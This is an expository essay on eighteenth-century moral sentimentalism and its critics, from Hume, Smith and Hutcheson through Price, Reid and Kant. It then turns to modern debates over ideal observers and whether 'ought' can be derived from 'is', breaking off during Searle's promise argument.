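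People learn from others how to judge themselves. Smith, in *The Impartial Spectator*, a set of extracts from his book, held that someone who grew up entirely alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face. But people may also learn their neighbours' prejudices. Smith wrote that when we judge ourselves, we refer to how others do judge us, how they would judge us under a certain condition, or how they ought to judge us. If the standard is how others do judge us, the impartial spectator is just public opinion. If it is how they ought to judge us, we need to know right from wrong before we can consult him. How they would judge us under a certain condition is the most promising standard, but only if we can state the condition.

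### How Hume and Smith explained disagreement

Both philosophers knew that whole nations disagree about morals. In *A Dialogue*, Hume has a well-travelled friend, Palamedes, make the case against him by describing a country named Fourli. Its most admired citizen, Alcheic, has married his sister, pays court to a male student, and killed his own child when he was short of money. He also helped stab to death a friend who had saved his life and left him a large part of his fortune. His fellow citizens consider this killing the noblest thing he ever did. Palamedes then reveals that he took nearly all of this from ancient Athens, and the murder from the assassination of Julius Caesar. The narrator replies by describing modern Frenchmen, who boast of seducing their friends' wives and kill close friends in duels over a joke. He thinks the Athenians would have been just as disgusted by them.

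According to Hume, people everywhere praise qualities because they are useful or agreeable, to their possessor or to others, but they disagree about which qualities those are. His narrator compares this to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountains and flow under the same gravity, one north and the other south.

Some moral disagreements arise because people are mistaken about consequences. The ancients praised the murder of tyrants because they thought it preserved liberty, and Hume believed they would have changed their minds if someone had clearly shown them its disadvantages. An Athenian father who killed his newborn child would have said he did it out of love, because he thought poverty was a greater evil than a death the child could not dread or feel. Other disagreements arise because circumstances differ. Courage is more useful in wartime, and luxury that would ruin a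 Swiss might encourage industry in an Englishman. Neither kind of disagreement threatens the convergence assumption, which concerns informed people in the same circumstances.

But Hume also thought that customs can incline people towards the useful or towards the agreeable. The French, he wrote, had given up some of the pleasures of family life for those of society. Both are good, and it is hard to have both in full. A Frenchman and an Athenian could know everything about the effects of each way of life and still prefer different ones. Hume had shown that they care about the same things, but not that they would reach the same verdict.

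Palamedes also objects that two men who lived very differently were each widely admired in their own age. The ancient philosopher Diogenes renounced dependence on other people, satisfied his desires in public and scorned religion, while the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal dwelt on his own weakness, refused innocent pleasures and believed fervently. The narrator replies that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that nobody can predict what will please people who live under the illusions of philosophy or religion. This reply removes the counterexamples, but it also excludes a large part of humanity from the evidence.

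Hume was warier of apparent agreement in *Of the Standard of Taste*. Everyone praises "virtue" partly because the word is a term of praise, and anyone who used it to condemn people would not know the language. The agreement weakens once people describe particular cases. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admired prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses lies even when he doesn't need to, while Fénelon has Ulysses' son risk his life to avoid telling a lie.

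Hume accepted that some differences in artistic taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and we choose favourite authors as we choose friends, because they resemble us. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* even argues that good critics together set the standard because their verdicts include these blameless differences, not because they all agree.

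Hume was much less tolerant about morals. He thought that a modern reader can excuse Homer's princesses for fetching water but should not try to share Homer's admiration for brutal heroes. He wrote that a man confident of his moral standard is right to guard it. But Homer's audience was presumably confident too, and Hume had begun the same essay by noting that even the most arrogant person hesitates when he sees that all sides are equally sure. Hume also gave no reason why a gentle man and a bold man are blameless if they prefer different poets but not if they prefer different virtues.

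Smith instead attributed the discordant moral opinions of different ages and nations mainly to custom and fashion. He thought these affect morals less than taste, because people can get used to almost any style of furniture or dress but no custom would reconcile them to Nero's conduct. He also thought a nation's manners usually suit its situation. For instance, hardiness suits people in harsh conditions, and sensitivity suits those in comfort. He held that custom does the most harm in particular practices, and his worst example was the killing of newborn children in ancient Greece.

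Hume's Athenian father has tender feelings and a debatable opinion about poverty. But if Smith was right that habit had corrupted the Athenians' feelings about infanticide, more information would not have been enough to change those feelings. The convergence assumption lists ignorance and partiality as sources of error, and a man whose feelings have hardened through habit may be neither ignorant nor partial. Smith took comfort in thinking that no society could survive for a moment if people generally behaved as they did in this one practice. That plausibly limits how far the morals of a whole society can go wrong, but a society can survive with many cruel practices, as Athens did.

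### Putnam's objection

Hume believed that informed and impartial people feel alike, which Putnam called a "comfortable eighteenth-century assumption". Putnam thought this assumption allowed Hume to deny moral facts and still believe in moral wisdom. As Putnam states it, the assumption doesn't cover people who have something wrong with their personal constitution.

This is a little unfair to Hume, who had considered the evidence against the assumption and argued for a weaker one. He wrote in the *Enquiry* that nobody out for a walk would tread as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. He inferred that everyone has at least a cool preference for what helps people over what harms them, and left the strength of that preference open to dispute. But the weaker claim does not give him what Putnam thought he needed, because two people can both prefer help to harm and still disagree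 about a minister who enriched the ports but emptied the fishing villages.

The exception for people with something wrong with them has a clear basis in Hume's writings. He compared taste to the senses. We do not trust a feverish man about flavours or a jaundiced man about colours, and we take our standard from healthy organs. He also imagined a purely spiteful creature, who would enjoy whatever harmed society and disapprove of whatever benefited it, though he doubted that one existed.

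An exception like this makes the assumption untestable if disagreement is the only sign that someone is defective. But a doctor can diagnose jaundice from a patient's skin colour without asking him what colours he sees. Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both praise it, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume insisted that whether a critic has good sense, a delicate imagination and no prejudice is a question of fact, not feeling. If researchers could answer the same questions about moral judges before hearing their verdicts, the exception would not make the assumption untestable.

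Hume did not always follow his own advice. In the *Conclusion* of the second *Enquiry*, he claimed that men of sense everywhere reject fasting, celibacy, solitude and other "monkish virtues", and that only people as "delirious and dismal" as a religious fanatic would want the fanatic's company. His only evidence that these people are delirious is what they admire. Yet Pascal can hardly have lacked good sense in general, and Hume himself called him a man of parts and genius.

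Moral judgement also has fewer independent checks than wine tasting. The key found in the barrel proved that both tasters had detected something real. When Clara and Pierre disagree about the minister but already agree on what he did and what came of it, they have no similar fact left to discover that could settle the matter. Hume would find this hard to deny, since he held that we must know all the relevant facts before we approve or condemn. A researcher can test whether a judge is ill-informed or has money at stake, but it is much harder to test whether his feelings are sound without first deciding which feelings are right.

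### Whether agreement is part of what "good" means

Putnam read Hume as predicting that most impartial and well-informed people will approve of whatever is good. He denied that Hume built this agreement into the meaning of "good", though a number of commentators have supposed that Hume did. Someone who shouts "Encore!" at a concert may expect the rest of the audience to join in, but the word does not mean that they will.

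The difference matters if impartial people turn out to be evenly divided about the minister. If agreement is part of the meaning of "good", then it is false that he is good. If agreement was only a prediction, Hume was wrong about human psychology, and Clara can still call the minister good without misusing the word, although she would have less reason to expect anyone to listen.

Hume's remark about the crime of ingratitude and his definition of virtue support opposite views here, and the *Conclusion* contains evidence for both. Hume wrote there that someone who calls a man his enemy speaks the language of self-love, but someone who calls him vicious expresses sentiments that he expects his whole audience to share. The words "expresses" and "expects" support Putnam. But Hume had just written that the very notion of morals implies "some sentiment common to all mankind", which makes agreement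 more than something the speaker predicts. Perhaps he thought that people who use moral words assume agreement without asserting it. In that case, widespread disagreement would not make moral statements false, but it would defeat the purpose for which he thought people had invented moral language. He also wrote that the common sentiment makes "every man, or most men" agree, so a few dissenters would not have troubled him.

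### Ideal observers

Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues against trying to improve Hume's spectator by removing all his limitations. An ideal observer would know everything, favour nobody and take account of the effects on everyone. Hume's spectator considers only the usual effects of a character on a limited group of people. In the example, an ideal observer would count the losses next door as well as the gains at home, and would side with Pierre if those losses were large enough.

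Sayre-McCord thinks Hume's more modest standard is better suited to its purpose. People need a shared standard because their sympathies conflict even when nobody is being selfish. Two parents, for example, may quarrel because each cares about his own child. A standard can settle the quarrel only if both of them can apply it. Nobody can trace all the consequences of a minister's character, and people who disagree about the consequences will almost certainly disagree about what an all-knowing ideal observer would say. Sayre-McCord concedes that rough guesses about the ideal observer might sometimes be good enough. He compares moral judgement to colour judgement, where the standard we have settled on is how things look to people with normal sight in daylight. If human eyes were sensitive to ultraviolet light, we might have settled on a different standard.

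This explains why people would adopt Hume's standpoint, but it also makes their agreement less impressive. Examiners who mark essays only for spelling will agree closely, but we can't tell from their agreement which essays are good. Someone who thinks all suffering matters will object that Hume's spectators agree about the minister partly because they ignore his victims abroad. Sayre-McCord answers on Hume's behalf that the objector has to explain why we should care about people for whom we have no sympathy or other feeling. The shipowners' families could reply that Pierre has plenty of sympathy for them, but the rule about statesmen requires him to disregard it.

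The American philosopher Roderick Firth made the observer part of the meaning of moral words in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his view, to say that an act is wrong is roughly to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. In Sayre-McCord's summary, Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and is "omnipercipient", meaning he can vividly imagine all of them at once. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts to avoid circularity. If the observer had to know which acts are wrong, his disapproval could not explain what "wrong" means.

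According to ideal observer theory, there are moral truths only if ideal observers react alike. Richard Brandt, who had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's requirements and still react differently. One might have grown up among people who admired boldness and the other among people who admired gentleness. Even if each knows how he came to feel as he does and can imagine the other's upbringing in complete detail, neither will necessarily change how he feels. If they react differently to the minister, it is false that every ideal observer would approve of him and also false that every ideal observer would disapprove. The theory then implies that he is neither good nor bad, and the same is true of everyone else they disagree about.

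A defender can answer that such vivid imagination would wear away the effects of upbringing. Perhaps it would, but this is a guess, since there is no omniscient observer to test it on. The defender can also say that an act is wrong only relative to a group of observers who react alike, but that gives up the "absolutism" in Firth's title. A third option is to add requirements until the observers agree. Firth had already required that the observer be normal in all other respects, because otherwise a well-informed and consistent creature with Hume's disinterested malice might qualify. But if "normal" means "like most people", then what is right depends partly on the quirks of the majority. If it means "having the right feelings", Firth's definition relies on the idea it was supposed to explain.

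## Eighteenth-century objections to the theory

Two centuries before Firth, Hutcheson's first critics asked how anyone could tell which feelings were the right ones. In March 1725 the London Journal printed an anonymous letter praising his *Inquiry*. Aaron Garrett, in his introduction to a modern edition of Hutcheson's *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), says that Hutcheson wrote the letter himself. Gilbert Burnet, a royal chaplain and follower of Samuel Clarke, wrote in to disagree. According to Tilley's *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (2012), the exchange ran until Christmas, with five letters from Burnet and three from Hutcheson.

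### Whether the moral sense is a good one

Burnet agreed that virtue pleases us, but he did not trust the pleasure. In a letter quoted by Boeker (2022), in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense*, he asked for "some further test, some more certain rule" to tell him whether his moral sense agreed with the truth. Until he had one, he wrote, he could not enjoy the pleasure without a secret uneasiness. In July he argued that we already have such a test:

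1. We judge our feelings, and even our moral sense, to be reasonable.
2. We do so because they prompt us to do what reason approves.
3. So reason is the measure of right and wrong, and the moral sense is not.

Burnet also wanted morality to have the kind of certainty that mathematics has. He thought that a moral claim founded on a principle of reason rests on something self-evident, while one founded on a natural affection rests on something nobody can prove.

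Other rationalists applied the same worry to God. If right and wrong depend on how our moral sense is made, God could have made a species that approved of cruelty, and would have had no moral reason to prefer our design to theirs. Balguy, in *The foundation of moral goodness* (1728), asked whether God's kindness is a perfection. If it is not, we should not ascribe it to him. If it is, there must be a reason why kindness is better than its opposite, and that reason is the foundation of morality. Without such a reason, Balguy concluded, God would be acting on blind impulse.

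Hutcheson answered Burnet in the second half of the 1728 book, the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*, by distinguishing exciting reasons from justifying reasons. He argued that reasons that excite action presuppose desires, and that reasons that justify it presuppose a moral sense. Saying that we should pursue the public good because a hundred happy people are more than one will not move anyone who is indifferent to other people's happiness. A hundred stones are also more than one, Hutcheson pointed out, but that gives a man no reason to pile them up unless he likes heaps. If we say instead that God wants the public good, we have to explain why we should want what God wants. We might answer that he is our benefactor, but then we are relying on a desire to please benefactors, or on our approval of people who do.

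Hutcheson also used the distinction to answer the question about the other species. He imagined one person whose moral sense approves of kindness and another whose moral sense approves of malice. Each would at first think the other's sense perverted. If we ask what justifies preferring the first, we have to consult a moral sense, and ours is of the first kind. If we ask what would move someone to prefer it, the answer depends on what he wants. An observer with no moral sense could see that the second person is worse off, because he enjoys the conduct that makes his neighbours want to destroy him. But that judgement is like calling a palate healthy because it enjoys wholesome food. A malicious observer with nothing to fear would rather that everyone had the second kind of sense. Hutcheson concluded that we cannot call the moral sense itself morally good or evil, just as we cannot call the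 sense of taste itself sweet or bitter.

Hutcheson replied to Balguy in a footnote to the third edition. An ultimate end is by definition something we want for no further reason, so if that makes a desire blind, then everyone desires his own happiness blindly. The same problem applies to the rationalists' God. If he does what is fit, he must have a reason for preferring it to what is unfit. That reason would have to be some earlier fitness, and he would need a reason for regarding that one too. This is a good reply because it shows that Balguy must also accept something for which no further reason can be given.

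The comparison with taste is much less convincing. Smith objected in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that if we saw a man applauding a tyrant's barbarous execution of an innocent person, we would readily call his moral feelings vicious. So we do judge moral faculties, as Burnet said. Hume suggested how a sentimentalist might explain this near the end of the *Treatise*, where he wrote that when we turn the moral sense on itself and its origin in sympathy, we approve of what we find. On this view, Burnet's question makes sense, and we answer it by using the moral sense again, much as we check a calculation by calculating. The moral sense could fail this test. People who learned that they admired courage only because they feared strong men might well admire it less.

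But the other species might also pass the test. If their moral sense approved of malice, they would presumably approve of that sense because it spread misery. Self-approval therefore cannot show that we are right and they are wrong.

A sentimentalist does not have to say that such creatures would be right to approve of cruelty. He judges them by the only moral sense he has, his own, and so condemns their cruelty even though they approve of it. He cannot, however, say that they have overlooked something that better reasoning would reveal. Burnet could say that, but he would have to identify the mistake without relying on his own approval of kindness. Calling his principle self-evident doesn't help much, since the other species may find the opposite principle just as evident.

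Tilley points out that Hutcheson's distinction raises its own problem, because if approval is a sensation and only desires move people, it is unclear how approving of an act could lead anyone to do it. Tilley thinks Hutcheson worried about this and never found a satisfactory answer. The problem is awkward for sentimentalists because Hume's argument from motivation begins with the premise that moral judgements influence what people do.

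### Price on where moral ideas come from

Hutcheson had another argument for a moral sense, which relied on Locke's theory of ideas. A simple idea is one that we cannot analyse into others, such as the idea of sweetness. The argument runs:

1. The ideas of moral good and evil are simple.
2. Reason compares and combines the ideas it receives, but never supplies a simple one.
3. So the ideas of moral good and evil come from a sense.

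Richard Price, a Welsh dissenting minister, accepted the first premise in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). He argued that if "right" meant "producing happiness", then saying that producing happiness is right would mean only that producing happiness produces happiness. Nobody would bother to dispute that, but people do dispute whether producing happiness is always right. Price thought that the same argument refutes the definition of "right" as "commanded by God".

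Price rejected the second premise because he thought the understanding supplies simple ideas of its own, including the idea of a cause. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first move and then the second, but we do not see that the second had to move. Yet we understand that whatever begins to happen must have a cause. He argued similarly about equality. Our eyes show us two lines, but noticing that they are equal requires a power that compares them. That power cannot be any one of the senses, because we can also compare a colour with a sound, and no single sense perceives both. If the understanding gives us these ideas, it might also give us the ideas of right and wrong.

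Hume had already offered a different explanation of the idea of a cause. He agreed that we never see one event compel another, but he argued that after watching many collisions, we feel our thoughts carried from the first ball to the second and mistake this feeling for something in the balls. Price's example therefore supports his objection only if Hume was wrong about causes.

Equality is a better example for Price, since nobody thinks two lines are equal because of how we feel about them. But Hume could accept this. He allowed that reason discovers such relations, and denied that wrongness is one of them. Two people who disagree about the lines can lay one on top of the other, but Clara and Pierre have no comparable way to settle their dispute about the minister.

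Price still had to show that right and wrong are among the ideas the understanding supplies. He asked his readers to consider what they are aware of when they condemn ingratitude, and expected them to find that they perceive a truth about it and don't merely have a sensation. Hume had also asked his readers to examine their own response to wrongdoing, but expected them to find a feeling. Price also argued that if "wrong" named a sensation, no action could be wrong, since an action is not a sensation. But a nettle is not a sensation either, and we still call its sting painful because of what it makes us feel. A sentimentalist can likewise say that an action is wrong because of what it makes a suitable spectator feel.

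Price believed that human reason is too weak and slow to guide us alone, and that God gave us instincts such as compassion to help it. He and Hutcheson could therefore agree about how a kind person usually feels and acts. Price refuted an important argument of Hutcheson's, that simple ideas must come from a sense. But he established only that our ideas of right and wrong *might* come from the understanding.

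### Reid on what we say when we approve

Thomas Reid, who succeeded Smith as professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, began with what people say. In *Morals* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of a 1788 essay), he imagined a friend saying first that another man acted well, and then that he got a very agreeable feeling from the man's conduct. If approval is only a feeling, the two remarks should mean the same, but Reid gave two reasons why they do not. The first remark is about the man, while the second is about the speaker. We can also deny the first without giving offence, because reasonable people differ about such things, but to deny the second is to accuse the friend of lying, since he must know what he felt.

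Reid added that every known language has sentences like the first. One language might contain an absurdity for a while, because an eminent person had introduced it and others had copied him, but Reid could not believe that all languages had contained the same one throughout history. He also mocked Hume's claim that, once we know all the facts, we have nothing left to do but feel. On that view, Reid said, a judge who has heard all the evidence has nothing left to decide, and we ought to call him a feeler.

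The objection refutes the view that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own feeling. Hume sometimes wrote as if he held this view, but a sentimentalist can hold others. If "the minister acted well" means that he would please a suitable spectator, it is a judgement about the minister, and Pierre can deny it without calling Clara a liar. If Clara is expressing a feeling rather than reporting one, Pierre can express the opposite feeling, as one member of an audience may boo while another cheers.

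The second option faces a difficulty that Reid did not raise, which Peter Geach made well known in the 1960s. Someone who says "If the minister acted well, he deserves a pension" is not expressing approval of the minister. Yet if she later decides that he did act well, she can infer that he deserves the pension, so "acted well" must mean the same in the conditional as in her later judgement. This is hard to explain if the meaning of the words is the approval they express.

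Reid's argument from language is also limited, because the way people talk is good evidence that they mean to make moral judgements, but not that any of those judgements are true. An error theorist could accept everything Reid says about moral language and still hold that all of these judgements are mistaken.

Reid nevertheless included feeling in approval. He thought a single word often covers several mental acts that always occur together. Hunger, for example, is an unpleasant sensation combined with a desire to eat. When Reid considered his response to a man who exerted himself nobly in a good cause, he found a judgement that the man deserved esteem, an agreeable feeling, and the esteem itself, which included caring about the man's success and reputation. But he thought the feeling depends on the judgement, as fear depends on believing that something bad may happen. If he learned that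 the man had been bribed, the agreeable feeling and the esteem would disappear at once.

Hutcheson could explain the bribe example as well as Reid could. He held that our moral perceptions change only when our opinion of a person's motives changes, and news of a bribe changes that opinion. The example shows only that approval depends on a factual belief about motives, but Reid needed to show that it depends on a moral belief.

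Guilt is a better example for this purpose. Boeker quotes Catharine Trotter Cockburn, who wrote in 1743 that the uneasiness we feel after doing wrong is a consequence of an obligation and not its foundation. People who condemn themselves must already think they had an obligation. A sentimentalist might follow Smith and say they are imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about them. But then a thought about what deserves blame seems to come before the guilt, much as Reid said.

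Reid accepted more of Hume's theory than his mockery suggests. He was even willing to say that ingratitude consists of circumstances that arouse blame in us because of how our minds are made. He denied only that this makes blame a mere feeling. We can do geometry only because our minds are made in a certain way, but the truth of a theorem does not depend on how they are made. If moral judgements are like theorems in this respect, the differently made species is wrong about cruelty. Reid thought the first principles of morals are self-evident, so he faced the same difficulty as Burnet in convincing anyone who did not find them so.

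### Kant and beings without our feelings

Immanuel Kant had once admired Hutcheson. In an essay published in 1764, he wrote that Hutcheson and others had made a good beginning in the study of moral feeling. By the time he published the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* in 1785, he thought that no feeling could be the foundation of morality. His argument was roughly this:

1. A moral requirement binds every rational being, whatever that being happens to want or feel.
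2. A requirement that rests on a feeling binds only beings that have the feeling.
3. Some rational beings may lack any given feeling.
4. So moral requirements do not rest on feelings.

Kant added that feelings vary endlessly in strength, so they cannot provide a uniform standard, and nobody can judge validly for others by consulting his own feelings. He described a kind man whose grief has extinguished all his sympathy. The man can still help people in need, but their distress no longer moves him. Kant thought that if the man helps them anyway, simply because it is his duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Hutcheson thought we approve of actions because they come from benevolence, so he would admire this one much less.

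A sentimentalist should distinguish two senses of "binds". Suppose that the partner who sold the merchant's secrets is incapable of gratitude, sympathy or shame. We can still condemn him, because the disapproval is ours and doesn't depend on his feelings. In that sense, a morality based on feeling binds everyone, including people who feel nothing. But if "binds" means that the partner had a reason to keep the secrets whatever he wanted, Hutcheson has to deny that such a morality binds him, because he held that exciting reasons presuppose desires. The second premise is true only in this second sense.

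Kant thought the partner did have such a reason. He held that we should act only on principles we could also will everyone to follow. If everyone trusted with secrets sold them when it was profitable, no merchant would trust anyone with secrets, and there would be none to sell. The partner's plan works only because other people do not behave as he does, so he is making an exception for himself. He might accept all this and ask why he should care. A plan that depends on other people's honesty is not obviously irrational if they are in fact honest. To answer him, Kant has to show that reason alone forbids making an exception of oneself, which Hutcheson and Hume denied.

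Kant knew that he had not yet proved this. He wrote in the *Groundwork* that his analysis showed what morality must be if it is not an illusion, and he tried to complete the proof in the last part of the book. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he gave up trying to derive the moral law from anything more basic and called our awareness of it a "fact of reason". A sentimentalist can therefore agree that feelings could not support a requirement that binds every rational being, but doubt that any such requirement exists.

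Hume had seen this problem more than forty years earlier. In March 1740, before the last volume of the *Treatise* appeared, he sent Hutcheson the passage comparing vice and virtue to sounds and colours. In it, he called this discovery a "mighty advancement of the speculative sciences", and he asked Hutcheson whether he had put the point "a little too strong". The printed book has "considerable" instead of "mighty". In the same letter, he wrote that he wished he could avoid concluding that morality, if it depends on feeling, concerns only human nature and human life. He argued that morality would be the same for all rational beings if reason determined it, but that only experience can assure us that others share our feelings, and we have no experience of beings superior to us. He reminded Hutcheson that critics had often pressed this objection. Hume accepted the inference Kant later drew,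 but did not think it refuted his theory.

Kant also gave feeling a place in morality, though not as its foundation. He described respect for the moral law as a feeling that reason produces in us. Price and Reid likewise thought a person first judges and then feels. Whether they were right about the order is partly a question of psychology, but Kant's claim about authority is not. Even if a feeling came before every moral judgement anyone ever made, reason might still justify some of them and not others.

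Putnam pointed out that even if Kant is read as treating moral statements as commands, he held, unlike Hume, that reason can justify them. If that position is coherent, someone can deny that there are moral facts and still reject the fact-value dichotomy, which implies that only factual judgements can be justified. The partner could then fairly demand an argument for the command he broke, even though there was no moral fact for him to discover.

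## Whether "ought" can be derived from "is"

An argument for that command would need premises, and Hume doubted that facts alone could supply them. In the last paragraph of the *Treatise* section on reason and morals, he remarked that every moralist he had read begins by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, using sentences that contain "is" or "is not", and then suddenly switches to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". He thought the change was easy to miss but extremely important. He thought that since "ought" expresses a new relation, the writer should explain how it can follow from relations "entirely different from it", which he said "seems altogether inconceivable".

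Hume asked for an explanation, but later philosophers turned his request into the law that no set of wholly non-moral premises entails a moral conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are all true. For example, "God commands us to keep secrets" does not entail "We ought to keep secrets". The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that we ought to do whatever God commands, but that premise is itself a moral claim.

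Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads Hume's paragraph as applying a general principle, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. This is true of syllogisms, which Hume probably had in mind. For example, "this is binding" follows from "all promises are binding" and "this is a promise", and both of its terms appear in those premises. Rationalists can accept the principle, because they can hold that some moral premises are self-evident. The rationalist Ralph Cudworth made much the same point before Hume, and Reid accepted it after him. But modern logic also covers valid arguments that are not syllogisms, and some of these introduce new terms in their conclusions.

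### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in a 1949 book but later changed his mind. In *The autonomy of ethics*, Prior (1960) pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because an "either–or" statement is true as long as one side of it is.

To see the damage this does, let P be "The partner kept the merchant's secrets" and let Q be "The partner ought to compensate the merchant". Two arguments are valid:

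1. P. Therefore, P or Q.
2. P or Q. Not P. Therefore, Q.

Suppose that P and its denial are both non-moral and that Q is moral. P entails "P or Q", so if "P or Q" is moral, a moral conclusion follows from a non-moral premise. If "P or Q" is non-moral, then it and the denial of P are two non-moral premises that together entail Q, which is moral. Hume's law, which says that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone, is false either way.

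Putting "P or Q" into a third class of mixed sentences does not resolve the dilemma, as Humberstone explains in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024). Hume's law was supposed to rule out deriving a moral conclusion from premises that all lie outside the moral class, and a mixed premise lies outside it too. Humberstone also gives a version of the dilemma that needs only the first argument and the assumption that the denial of a non-moral sentence is always non-moral. If Hume's law is true, "P or Q" is non-moral because it follows from P. Its denial, "neither P nor Q", is therefore non-moral as well. But "neither P nor Q" entails "not Q", so "not Q" is non-moral, and so is the denial of "not Q", which is just Q. This contradicts the assumption that Q is moral.

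Still, nobody could use Prior's arguments to find out whether the partner owes anything. The first has a true premise only if he kept the secrets, and the second has true premises only if he did not. Toomas Karmo based a repair on this observation in 1988. As Humberstone describes it, Karmo classified a sentence as moral in a given situation if changing the ethical standard would change its truth value. If the partner kept the secrets, "P or Q" is true on every ethical standard, so it is non-moral. If he sold them, its truth depends entirely on Q, so it is moral. Under this classification, no argument leads from true, non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. The drawback is that we may need to know what the partner did before we can tell whether a sentence is moral, which other repairs try to avoid.

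### Idle words

Pigden observed that Prior's trick works just as well with hedgehogs. If tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. This conclusion contains the word "hedgehogs", but any other noun would have done. Pigden calls such a word vacuous, and he proved that every new non-logical word in the conclusion of a valid argument is vacuous:

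*If premises K entail a conclusion X, and the term F occurs in X but not in K, then K also entails whatever sentence results from replacing F throughout X with another term of the same grammatical type.*

To prove this, suppose that replacing F with some term G made the argument invalid. Then K could be true while the new conclusion was false. But K does not mention F, so we could reinterpret F to mean what G means without affecting K. K would then be true and X false, so K did not entail X in the first place.

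"The partner kept the secrets" therefore entails "He kept the secrets or he ought to compensate the merchant", but it equally entails "He kept the secrets or he ought *not* to compensate the merchant". Prior's second argument is not a counterexample to Hume's law, because "ought" already appears in its premises. The law still holds if it is restated as the claim that "ought" cannot appear non-vacuously in a conclusion unless it appears in the premises.

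Pigden's proof does not apply to logical words such as "not" and "all", whose meanings logicians hold fixed. Many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word too, and count "ought implies can" as a law of logic. If they are right, "The partner cannot pay" entails "It is not the case that he ought to pay". Here "ought" is not vacuous, because the argument fails if "refuses" replaces it. Pigden replies that "ought implies can" is not a law of logic. Martin Luther held that God necessarily foreknows every human act, so sinners cannot do otherwise, and yet they ought to. Luther may well have been wrong, but he did not contradict himself. This seems a good reply about that one principle, but Pigden has to go much further and deny that "ought" has any special logic at all.

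### Changing which worlds are best

*Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell, 2010) compares Hume's law with other barriers to entailment that hardly anyone disputes. No number of statements about particular ravens entails that all ravens are black, and no description of the past entails a description of the future. Prior's trick produces apparent counterexamples to these barriers too, so the paper looks for a single way to defend them all.

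For Hume's law, they used models made up of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. One world is the actual one, and some are morally satisfactory. "The partner ought to pay" is true if he pays in every satisfactory world. For example, a model could have two worlds, A and B, where A is the actual one. The partner sold the secrets in both worlds but pays the merchant only in B.

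| Sentence | Only B is satisfactory | Only A is satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| He sold the secrets | true | true |
| He ought to compensate the merchant | true | false |
| He kept the secrets or he ought to compensate the merchant | true | false |

Restall and Russell called a sentence descriptive if changing which worlds are satisfactory never turns it from true to false. They called a sentence normative if, starting from any model in which it is true, we can make it false by changing the satisfactory worlds or adding new worlds. They proved that no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. The sentence in the last row is neither descriptive, as the table shows, nor normative, because in a model where the partner did keep the secrets, no change to the satisfactory worlds will make it false. The theorem does not apply to it, so Prior's dilemma does not arise.

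Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that the theorem leaves out typical moral claims and so is of little use as a law. In Restall and Russell's logic, "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is equivalent to "Either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", so it is neither descriptive nor normative. "Every citizen ought to vote" and "No student may cheat" are also neither.

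Gillian Russell later agreed, and in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) she counts a sentence as normative if there is at least one model in which a change of satisfactory worlds turns it from true to false. Prior's "P or Q" and the sentence about Jane are now normative. Under her new theorem, descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true whichever worlds we make satisfactory. To prove it, suppose this condition fails. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and a change of satisfactory worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the change. Since the premises are then true and the conclusion is false, the premises do not entail the conclusion.

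Prior's first argument falls under the exception. His second does not begin from descriptive premises, because "P or Q" and "not P" can together change from true to false. "Ought implies can" is no longer a problem either, because if the partner pays in no possible world, he pays in no satisfactory world, whichever worlds count as satisfactory.

The exception covers every entailment from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, so the theorem rules none of them out. If descriptive premises are true, they remain true after any change in which worlds are satisfactory, and so does whatever they entail. The theorem does establish that a normative conclusion drawn from descriptive premises must hold on every possible view of which worlds are satisfactory. Descriptive premises could entail a plain "He ought to pay" only if they entailed that he pays in every possible world. This result is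 weaker than the slogan "no ought from is", but it captures what people wanted from the slogan, because a conclusion that holds on every moral view cannot help anyone choose between those views.

### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle offered a derivation that looks nothing like Prior's. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, started from a man's words and ended with what he ought to do:

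1. Jones told Smith that he hereby promised to pay him five dollars.
2. In saying so, Jones made Smith a promise.
3. He thereby undertook an obligation to pay.
4. He is under an obligation to pay.
5. He ought to pay.

Searle filled the gaps with further premises that he considered factual or true by definition. These were that the circumstances were normal (Jones was not acting in a play, for instance), that to promise is to undertake an obligation, and that other things are equal, so no more urgent duty overrides the promise.

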